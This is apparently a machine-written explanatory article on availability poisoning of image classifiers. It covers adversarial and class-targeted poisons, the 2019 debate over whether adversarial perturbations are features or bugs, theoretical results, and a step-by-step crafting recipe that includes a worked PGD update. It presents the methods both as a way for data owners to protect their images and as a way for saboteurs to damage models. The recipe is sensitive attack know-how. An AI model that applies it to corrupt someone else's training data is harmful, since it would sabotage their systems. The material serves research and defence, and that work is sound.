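# Adversarial Examples as Training-Set Poison: Untargeted and Class-Targeted Attacks on Availability

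## Poisoning a whole training set with small perturbations

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Availability poisoning is the form that makes the model perform badly on all kinds of ordinary test data. Early attacks of this kind targeted spam filters and other simple classifiers. Attacks on deep neural networks came later, and the best-known ones change every image in a training set too slightly for most people to notice, while leaving every label correct.

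An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or truck. A deep neural network does this using many adjustable values called parameters. Training uses labelled images to adjust the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network classifies correctly. Most experiments on availability poisoning use CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, where random guessing is 10% accurate.

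### The poisoner and the victim

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) calls the two parties in the usual set-up the poisoner and the victim. The poisoner may change every image in a labelled training set, each by no more than a small fixed amount called the perturbation budget, but may not change the labels or revise the images after releasing them. The victim then trains a network from scratch on the altered set. The poisoner does not know the network's architecture, its random starting parameters or the victim's training routine. The poisoner succeeds if the trained network has low clean accuracy.

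This kind of poison is hard to clean up because the labels are already correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that the perturbed images would do the same harm even if experts relabeled every one. Filtering does not help much either, because if the poisoner has altered every image, a perfect filter would remove the whole training set.

Two better-known kinds of poisoning have different aims. In a backdoor attack, the poisoner trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and to work normally otherwise. In a targeted attack, the poisoner wants the model to misclassify a few chosen test images and get everything else right. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes both as violations of integrity, because they affect a small set of cases, and reserves "availability" for attacks that degrade the model on all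 samples. Backdoor and targeted attacks also alter less of the training data, usually under 10% according to *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025).

A poisoner cannot mount an availability attack by combining many targeted ones. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) note in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* that some targeted attacks perturb up to a tenth of the training set to change the prediction on a single image, and that they often fail when aimed at more than a handful of images.

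The word "targeted" is confusing here because one kind of availability poison is called "class-targeted", meaning that the poisoner pushes all training images of a class toward the same chosen wrong class. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack as targeted or indiscriminate according to the test samples it affects, and as specific or generic according to the wrong answers it seeks. In these terms, a class-targeted poison is indiscriminate and specific.

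### Who might want this, and how much data they must control

Much of the recent work treats the poisoner as the injured party. Companies and individuals put pictures online, other companies scrape them, and the owners have little say in how they are used. Fowl and colleagues consider social media companies, which could perturb users' photos before showing them so that a scraper's model learns nothing useful. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) starts with a person who posts a selfie and does not want it in a commercial training set. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) describes an owner who agrees to release some internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a working model from it. The language of attack fits these cases poorly, and some authors reverse it. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang,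 Chen and colleagues, 2026), the person who adds the perturbation is the "protector" and the scraper is the "adversary".

A saboteur could use the same methods. Tao and colleagues mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competitors' products, which the company denied. They also mention a survey of 28 organisations in which practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. A saboteur has a harder job than a data owner, because the saboteur needs the victim to deploy the model, and NIST observes that availability poisoning usually does enough damage to show up in routine performance figures. An owner who wants to deter scrapers may be glad for them to find out that the data is worthless.

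A data owner or a saboteur would need to control nearly all the victim's data. Yu and Sakuma found that existing availability attacks weaken considerably once 20% of the training set is clean. Fowl and colleagues report that a victim model trained on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 reached 6.25% accuracy, but one trained with one clean image in ten reached 85.34%. Training on the clean tenth alone gave 82.30%, so the poisoned images added only about three points. A data owner can count this as a partial success because the scraper gained very little from the protected images, but a saboteur has failed because the victim has a usable classifier. Yu and Sakuma designed an attack for mixed data and report that it reduces accuracy by more than 30%, but the standard methods assume that all the training data is poisoned.

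Little is known about how well that assumption holds outside the laboratory. Feng and colleagues defend it for an owner who releases a complete dataset. It is less plausible for a social media company, whose users post the same photos elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found little evidence beyond controlled benchmarks that protective perturbations of any kind work.

### The two-level objective

What the poisoner wants can be written as one optimization problem nested inside another. Let $x_i$ be a training image with label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ the perturbation added to it, $F$ the victim's network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss. Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary images, and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. The poisoner seeks

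$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i).$$

The lower line is the victim's training, which finds the parameters that minimize the loss on the perturbed images. The upper line is the poisoner's goal, which is to choose perturbations so that those same parameters give a large loss on clean images. Clean data in the training set adds a term to the lower line that conflicts with the upper one, because the victim is then also lowering the loss on clean images, where the poisoner wants it high. Yu and Sakuma suspect that this conflict is why existing methods work poorly when the training set mixes clean and perturbed data.

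The problem is intractable for deep networks. To improve the perturbations by gradient steps, the poisoner has to know how the final test loss changes when a training pixel changes. The pixel affects the loss through $\theta(\delta)$, the result of an entire training run. Each gradient step on the perturbations would therefore require training a network to completion and differentiating back through every update.

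In simple models such as logistic regression, the training loss is convex, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. One can differentiate this zero-gradient condition to calculate how the minimum shifts when a training point moves. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, this takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to the square. The small digit-reading network in their experiments had more than 450,000 parameters, so the matrix would have about 200 billion entries. Practitioners also stop training deep networks well short of an exact minimum, so the zero-gradient condition does not hold precisely.

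Their own method replaces the full training run with a limited number of gradient steps, then retraces those steps backwards without storing them. It worked on simpler models such as logistic regression, whose error rose from 2% to 4.3% when ten poisoned images were added to a training set of 1,000. The same number of images raised the digit-reading network's error only slightly. This was a proof of concept with about 1% poison, so it is limited evidence about altering a whole training set. There was still no practical attack of this kind on deep networks.

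### Adversarial examples, PGD and the budget

Later poisoning attacks borrowed adversarial examples, which were developed for a different purpose. An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but that an already trained model misclassifies. To make one, an attacker holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

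The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points near the same image and found that the runs ended at similar losses, so they regard it as about the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Replacing the plus sign with a minus makes the same procedure lower the loss, and some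 poisons use this version.

The usual budget is 8/255. Digital images store each pixel as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the budget lets each value change by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range. A pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) can therefore end up anywhere between (192, 112, 32) and (208, 128, 48). The subscript in $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ means that the limit applies to each value separately, so every value in the image can change at once. In practice, most change by the full 8 or close to it.

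Huang and colleagues follow earlier work on adversarial examples in treating changes of this size as imperceptible, which is partly a convention. Fowl and colleagues call changes of half the size, 4/255, "almost imperceptible", and suggest a smaller budget for anyone who needs images closer to the originals.

### Three shortcuts

Three families of attack drop the victim's training run from the calculation and solve an easier problem instead:

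- An adversarial poison raises the error of a fixed, already trained network, the crafting model, on each training image.
- A hypocritical perturbation lowers the error of a fixed, already trained network on each training image.
- Error-minimizing noise lowers the error of a network that the poisoner trains alongside the noise, alternating between the two.

All of these attacks leave each image's correct label in place. None of them computes what the victim model will learn, so there is no mathematical guarantee that it will fail, and the evidence for each attack is experimental. They also depend on perturbations computed on one network affecting another. There is some reason to expect this, since adversarial examples made for one model often deceive a separately trained one, as Zhang and colleagues note. But deceiving a trained model differs from misleading one that is still learning, and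 it seems odd that perturbations that raise the error and perturbations that lower it should both work as poison.

### Earlier attacks and the random-noise control

Three attacks that preceded adversarial poisons were designed to spoil the training of deep networks with small perturbations. Feng and colleagues' DeepConfuse trains a second network to generate the noise by simulating how a victim model learns from it. Shen, Zhu and Ma's *TensorClog* (2019) perturbs images so that the training gradients shrink toward zero and the victim's parameters barely change. Gradient alignment, from Fowl and colleagues' paper on proprietary data, shapes the perturbations so that each training step on them moves the network in a direction that would worsen its performance on clean images.

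The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, after training on CIFAR-10 altered in each of these ways with a budget of 8/255.

| Training data | Fowl and colleagues, alignment paper | Fowl and colleagues, adversarial-poison paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.16% | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 36.83% | 53.67% |
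| DeepConfuse | not tested | 31.10% |

The two results for gradient alignment differ because the poisoner in the 36.83% test knew the victim's architecture and training details. When the same paper tested an independent training routine, accuracy rose to 55.34%, close to the later paper's 53.67%. TensorClog was at a disadvantage throughout because its designers meant it for victims who reuse a known, frozen network and train only the last part. DeepConfuse did best of the three but is slow. Tao and colleagues needed 7,412 minutes, about five days, to produce its noise for CIFAR-10, compared with 39 minutes for perturbations made with a fixed network.

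Random noise serves as the control, to test whether any change of 8/255 would ruin training. A network trained on images with random noise at this full budget still scored 90.52%. The later paper compares this with a clean accuracy of 94.56%, a drop of four points. However, the noise figure already appears in the alignment paper, where the clean network scored 93.16%, so the fairer estimate of the drop is under three points.

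Random noise does lower accuracy when every image in a class gets the same pattern. Tao and colleagues drew one random pattern for each class, and clean accuracy fell to 10.12%, no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues saw a similar drop, but only after about 15 passes through the data, so a victim who stopped early could avoid most of it. They attributed the difference between shared noise and noise drawn separately for each image to correlation with the label. Only the shared pattern predicts the class, so a network can fit its training set by learning the pattern and neglecting the picture.

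## The 2019 experiments on learning from adversarial perturbations

Much of what PGD adds to an image is a pattern that also occurs in ordinary images and helps networks classify them, unlike the random patterns that can spoil training when every image in a class shares one. The main evidence for this comes from an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They were studying why adversarial examples exist, not poisoning, but a simple change of labels turns one of their training sets into a poison.

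### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number. The number might measure how furry the picture looks, or something that no person would notice. They work with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and rescale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, meaning that for some $\rho > 0$

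$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

A useful feature is also robust if it still predicts the label after an adversary has chosen the worst perturbation from an allowed set $\Delta$. For some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the class on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it, for example by giving a picture of a dog a value typical of cats.

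Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks therefore learn many non-robust features and that PGD works by reversing them. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features.

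The rival explanation is that adversarial examples exploit accidents of one network, such as overfitting, which researchers called "bugs" in the debate that followed. The two explanations imply different results for a new network trained on the perturbations. If the perturbations contain only bugs, the new network should learn nothing from them that helps it with ordinary images.

### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

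The experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, the crafting model, on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image with label $y$, choose a target class $t$ and use PGD to lower the crafting model's loss on $t$.
3. Throw away the label $y$ and label the perturbed image $t$.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

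Ilyas and colleagues limited the total length of each perturbation (its L2 norm) to 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and ran PGD for 100 steps. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by a little over 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with the 8 that most poisons use. To a person, the training set looks like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.

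The experiments used two methods of choosing the target class $t$. In the random-target version, $t$ is drawn at random for each image. In the fixed-target version, $t$ is always the next class in the dataset's list, so every bird is labeled "cat" and every cat is labeled "deer". Both versions were repeated on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

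| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target version is the harder test of whether a network learns from the perturbations. With random targets, pictures of birds appear equally often under every label, so the perturbation is the only good guide to the label. With fixed targets, every picture of a bird is labeled "cat", so a network could fit the training set perfectly by learning to call birds cats. It would then misclassify every clean bird. A network that scores 43.7% on clean images must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, even though the visible content was easy to learn and would lead it to the wrong label.

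To measure how often the visible content had misled the fixed-target network, Ilyas and colleagues also tested it against shifted labels, counting "cat" as the right answer for a clean image of a bird. It scored 16.2%. The network had relied on the perturbations much more often than on the visible content. The result reversed when they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained crafting model, which relies much less on non-robust features. A network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

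The new network can have a different architecture from the crafting model. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, most often misclassified the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. A poisoner likewise relies on the crafting model and the victim's network learning similar features.

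### Could something else explain the result?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the paper, with the authors' replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether PGD might add faint traces of robust features to the images. For example, pushing a picture toward "frog" could make it slightly greener, and the new network could learn from the colour.

To test this, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier. Their linearity made it possible to prove that they were robust. Goh trained a linear model on the relabelled images using only those features, and it reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets. Random guessing gives 10%, so robust features explain some of the random-target result and apparently none of the fixed-target one. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches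 the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust features could account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a more flexible robust model might have found more leakage.

Ilyas et al. replied that this was one of their main reasons for including the fixed-target version, and gave an example with one feature that equals $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. Suppose that a perturbation can change the feature by at most 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the assigned label, and pushing each image toward its label creates a correlation of 0.1, which a network can learn from. With fixed labels, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", so the correlation starts at $-1$ and the same push raises it only to $-0.9$. The feature is still negatively correlated with the assigned label, so learning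 it would lower accuracy on clean images.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was simply being distilled from the crafting model, learning to imitate it through its outputs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered that the new network could not be copying the crafting model's parameters, since the experiment works across architectures. They added that if it was copying the model's features, that was their own hypothesis. Features that were useless on ordinary images would have produced a network that failed on them. Which description is right matters little to a poisoner, as long as perturbations computed on one network teach another network something about clean data.

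The formal definition was less successful. Goh pointed out in a separate comment that adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one produces a combination that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but argued that such combinations could not explain the fixed-target result, because PGD would reverse only the useless part and leave the robust part tied to the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

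### Perturbations that do not transfer

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that PGD could be altered to produce perturbations from which a network can learn almost nothing. To make a network classify a dog as an aeroplane, ordinary PGD may make the picture bluer, which adds a real clue because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted to deceive the network without adding such clues.

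The method uses ten extra networks $f_i$, trained on the same data as the attacked network $f$ but from different random starting parameters. The attack looks for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimizes

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The term on the left pushes $f$ toward the target class, while the sum keeps the ten other networks predicting the true class. A bluer background would make the other networks more likely to predict "aeroplane", which raises the sum, so the attack has to find changes that affect only $f$.

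With a budget of 8/255, the altered attack fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD's 99.6%. But when Nakkiran tried the same images on a freshly trained network, ordinary PGD produced the target class 52.1% of the time and the altered attack 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation, and again with a limit of 2.5 on the perturbation's total length.

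| Perturbation | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, 8/255 per value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, total length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, total length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show results for a new network trained on the relabelled images and tested on clean ones. When the perturbations did not transfer, the network learned from the visible content instead of the perturbations, and it classified most clean images of birds as cats. Its accuracy on the true labels was 2.5%, well below chance.

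Nakkiran also built a toy problem with no fragile features, in which a classifier must tell all-black images from all-white ones. The images had a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A classifier for this problem can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels failed under changes of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier, which suggests that the weakness came from overfitting.

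The authors replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from features, so fixing the bugs would not get rid of the problem. They added that a new network had learned nothing from perturbations that did not transfer, and that this strengthened the link between transfer and learnable features.

Their reply also argued, less convincingly, that if PGD added only a small trace of non-robust features, the new network would mostly follow the visible content, whereas theirs had followed the perturbations by 43.7% to 16.2%. Nakkiran's own PGD run with a budget of 8/255 gave the opposite result, with 23.7% for the perturbations and 40.4% for the visible content. Whether a network mostly follows the perturbations or the visible content seems to depend on the details of crafting and training.

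### Shifting the labels back

Nakkiran's comment ends with a short addendum on data poisoning. Its argument relies on class names being arbitrary to a network, because the ten outputs start out alike apart from random variation and the loss treats them the same way. If someone renames the classes throughout the training set, the trained network should behave as before but give the new names.

In the fixed-target experiment, the classes are numbered from 0 to 9, with 9 followed by 0. PGD pushes each training image from its original class $y$ toward class $y+1$, and the image is labeled $y+1$. After training on these images, the network assigns 43.7% of clean images to their true class.

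Suppose we subtract one from every training label and leave the images unchanged. An image from class $y$ that was labeled $y+1$ is now labeled $y$, which is correct. Because every label shifts in the same way, the new network's predictions also shift down by one, so it will classify clean images of class $y$ as $y-1$ in 43.7% of cases. Training on slightly perturbed images with correct labels therefore causes the network to make a specific error.

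CIFAR-10 lists bird, cat, deer and dog in that order.

| Picture | Pushed toward | Label in the 2019 experiment | Label after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Cat | Cat | Bird |
| Cat | Deer | Deer | Cat |
| Deer | Dog | Dog | Deer |

In the 2019 experiment, the network trains on pictures of birds that have non-robust cat features and the label "cat". It learns to associate these features with "cat", and because real cats have them too, it classifies many clean pictures of cats correctly. After the shift, the same pictures of birds have the label "bird", so the network learns to associate cat features with "bird" and classifies clean pictures of cats as birds. Likewise, it classifies clean pictures of dogs as deer because it trained on pictures of deer with dog features and the label "deer".

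The model's mistakes run in the opposite direction to the perturbations, so a poisoner who wants cats to be classified as birds has to perturb bird images toward "cat". Nakkiran expected that a poisoner could make a model rearrange the classes in any chosen way, such as swapping cats and dogs.

This is class-targeted poisoning, which Nakkiran described two years before the main 2021 papers by Fowl et al. and Tao et al. However, Nakkiran deduced it from published results, and the addendum includes no new training run. Tests that relabel actual poisons came later.

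The same reasoning gives the victim's clean accuracy. A network that predicted $y+1$ before the shift predicts $y$ after it, so its accuracy on shifted labels in the original experiment becomes its clean accuracy as a victim. This is 16.2% for the images that Ilyas and colleagues made. For Nakkiran's PGD images with a budget of 8/255 it is 40.4%, a serious loss but still far above the 6.25% that Fowl and colleagues later achieved on CIFAR-10. For the non-transferring perturbations it is 75.9%. Those images fool the crafting model almost perfectly but would make a poor poison, so a poisoner cannot predict how well an attack will work from the crafting model's error alone.

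The argument also depends on the fixed targets, because it requires a single renaming that turns every training label into the correct one. No such renaming exists with random targets, since pictures labelled "cat" come from all ten classes. The 63.3% result is therefore not direct evidence about a correctly labelled poison made with random targets.

### Why learning from perturbations works

None of the 2019 work proved that a network should be able to learn from perturbations. The first proof came from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, trained for an unlimited time on images that are almost orthogonal to one another, which roughly means that no two of them have much in common. Earlier researchers had shown that such a network classifies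 a new image $z$ by the sign of

$$f(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle, \qquad \lambda_n > 0.$$

The inner product $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ measures how similar the new image $z$ is to training image $x_n$. Each training image shifts the prediction toward its own class in proportion to this similarity.

To push an image toward class $t_n$ as efficiently as possible, an attacker moves it along the gradient of $f$. The perturbation is then

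$$\eta_n = \epsilon\, t_n\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

It may look like noise, but it is a weighted sum of the entire training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

If a new network trains on the perturbed images with labels $t_n$, and new weights $\lambda'_n$ take the place of $\lambda_n$, it classifies by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \epsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

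The left fraction comes from the mislabelled pictures. The right fraction comes from the perturbations and is the original network's rule multiplied by a positive number. The perturbations reinforce one another because each contains the factor $t_n$ and has the label $t_n$, and $t_n \times t_n$ is always 1. If the labels are random, the contributions of the pictures largely cancel out. For a test image that is slightly similar to all the training images, the pictures' share is at most of order $d/N$ and the perturbations' share is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$, where $d$ is the number of colour values and $N$ the number of images. With enough images, the perturbations' share is larger, and the new network agrees with the original one. The main exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images.

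Fixed targets are harder to explain. With two classes, a fixed target means $t_n = -y_n$, so the pictures' contributions all favor the wrong class instead of cancelling out. Under their assumptions, Kumano and colleagues found that the two terms then grow at the same rate, so the growth rate doesn't determine which is larger. Fixed targets are the case that matters for poisoning. Restoring the correct labels changes the sign of both terms, so the pictures push the victim toward the right answer and the perturbations push it toward the wrong one. The outcome depends partly on the budget $\epsilon$, which multiplies only the perturbations' term.

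Experiments with a larger network on CIFAR-10 show the same gap between random and fixed targets. With perturbations limited in total length, accuracy was 77.1% for random targets and 42.8% for fixed ones. With perturbations confined to a few pixels, it was 54.9% and 16.8%. The theory also predicts that a network can learn from perturbations added to pure noise instead of pictures. This worked on artificial data and to some extent on handwritten digits, with accuracy around 30%, but on CIFAR-10 the networks did no better than guessing. The proof also requires a perturbation budget smaller than the usual one by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, which is more than 200 for 50,000 images.

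A second paper, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki's *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops the orthogonality requirement and allows any data and any perturbation budget. It assumes instead that the hidden layer is so wide that the network's parameters barely change during training. Each perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that matters less as images get larger. The new network agrees with the original on a test image if a simplified formula for the original network gives the image a clear score, a similar formula for the new network does the same, and the two scores have the same sign.

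The requirement that the signs match comes close to assuming the conclusion, although the paper shows that it holds when a test image is consistently more similar to one class than to the other. Larger images always make agreement easier, while larger perturbation budgets, more data and longer training help only up to a point. Both papers deal with shallow networks, in which the "features" are simply the training images, and neither explains how a deep network learns from subtler patterns.

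### Features and bugs in later work

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features work well in supervised learning, where a network trains on labels, but are hardly usable under three self-supervised methods, in which a network first learns from images without labels. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This result weakens the claim that non-robust features are general properties of the data, but it has little effect on the poisoning argument, because the victim usually trains with labels.

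In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) followed up Nakkiran's point that features and bugs both exist by trying to measure how common each is. For every attacked network, they trained four more from different random starts. They measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average prediction for an image, and divided that change by the typical difference in prediction between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack affects the other networks about as much as a change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it exploits a bug specific to the attacked network.

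The result depended heavily on the budget. Among successful PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% scored below 0.1 with a budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Attacks can apparently exploit bugs with tiny changes but need larger ones to reverse features. The usual poisoning budget is large enough for nearly all PGD perturbations to involve features, which helps the poisoner.

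The score itself measures transfer, so using it alone to prove that transferable perturbations contain features would be circular. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for other differences. They repeated the fixed-target experiment and got 33.4% with ordinary PGD and 7.8% with Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations. They also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes from the network's training, this time to images perturbed by up to 16/255. The network still assigned ordinary PGD images to their target class 95.1% of the time. It did so for only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, and returned 85.7% of them to their true class.

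Training methods also affected the two kinds differently. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that small changes to its parameters do not raise the loss much. It cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The perturbation needed to alter the features stayed about the same size, so a victim who trained this way would probably still learn from a poison made of features.

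## How an adversarial poison is made

In 2021, Fowl and colleagues developed a working attack from Nakkiran's prediction and tested it by training new networks on correctly labelled adversarial examples.

### The algorithm and its two objectives

For CIFAR-10, the recipe has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18, the crafting model, on the clean training set for 40 passes through the data.
2. Freeze its parameters, written $\theta^*$.
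3. Give each training image a starting perturbation within the budget of 8/255.
4. Improve the perturbation with 250 steps of PGD. At each step, randomly flip or crop the perturbed image before passing it to the crafting model.
5. Save the perturbed image with its original label, and release the whole set.

Fowl and colleagues replace the victim's parameters in the two-level objective with the fixed $\theta^*$. For an untargeted poison, the poisoner then solves

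$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i).$$

Each perturbation $\delta_i$ now appears in only one term of the sum, so the poisoner can work on one image at a time.

For a class-targeted poison, the poisoner chooses a wrong class $g(y)$ for every class $y$ and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)).$$

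The function $g$ is a permutation that leaves no class in place, so each class is the target of exactly one other class. Fowl and colleagues move every label three places down the list. CIFAR-10's classes are, in order, airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. PGD therefore pushes airplanes toward "cat", cats toward "frog", frogs toward "truck" and, wrapping around to the start of the list, trucks toward "bird".

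The shift of three is arbitrary. The code that Fowl and colleagues published, *adversarial poisons* (2021), lets users choose any other permutation, and *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) shifts the labels by one. An earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), gives only the untargeted formula as its attack and uses class-to-class perturbations only to study the victim model's mistakes.

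Researchers often call both kinds of poison "error-maximizing", but the class-targeted formula does not literally maximize the error. The usual loss on a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to it. If the crafting model gives the target class a probability of $p$, the correct class can have at most $1-p$, so

$$L(F(x+\delta;\theta^*),\,y) \ge -\ln(1-p).$$

Pushing $p$ up to 0.99 therefore guarantees a loss of at least 4.6 on the correct label, which is a large error, but it does not guarantee a higher one. Suppose the crafting model gives "frog" 99% for two perturbed pictures of cats, and gives "cat" 1% for one and 0.0001% for the other. The losses on "cat" are 4.6 and 13.8, but the class-targeted objective has the same value for both.

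### One PGD step on one pixel

Wang and colleagues write out the PGD step with the random flips and crops included. For an untargeted poison it is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{\delta} L(F(\pi(x+\delta);\theta^*),\,y))\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a flip or crop drawn afresh at every step. For a class-targeted poison, the plus sign becomes a minus and $g(y)$ replaces $y$.

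This example uses the step size of Tao and colleagues, which is one fifth of the budget, or 1.6 on the 0-to-255 scale. The original pixel is (200, 120, 3), a strong orange. The poisoner has already changed it over several steps and has just computed a new gradient for an untargeted poison. The gradient values are invented.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 200 | 120 | 3 |
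| Value before this step | 208.0 | 121.6 | 1.4 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.002 | −0.040 | −0.0001 |
| Value after moving 1.6 | 209.6 | 120.0 | −0.2 |
| Range the budget allows | 192 to 208 | 112 to 128 | −5 to 11 |
| Value after clipping | 208.0 | 120.0 | 0 |

The gradient for red is positive, so raising the red value would raise the loss. But red is already 8 above its original value, the most the budget allows, so clipping returns it to 208. Green and blue both move down by 1.6, even though green's gradient is 400 times as large as blue's, because the sign function discards the size. Green needs no clipping. Blue falls below zero, which is within the budget but isn't valid in an image file, so Tao and colleagues also clip each value to the valid range after every step.

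With this step size, a colour value can go from its original level to the edge of the budget in five steps. The remaining steps are still useful because the gradient changes as the rest of the image changes. If the gradient for a value at one edge of its range reverses and stays reversed, the value moves back toward the other edge.

The random flips and crops imitate the victim's training. Most people train image classifiers on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture, and a perturbation that depended on exact pixel positions might stop working under these changes. The flips and crops have to be differentiable, meaning that the poisoner can trace the gradient back through them to the original picture. If the picture was mirrored, for instance, the gradient computed for a pixel on the left belongs to the matching pixel on the right of the original.

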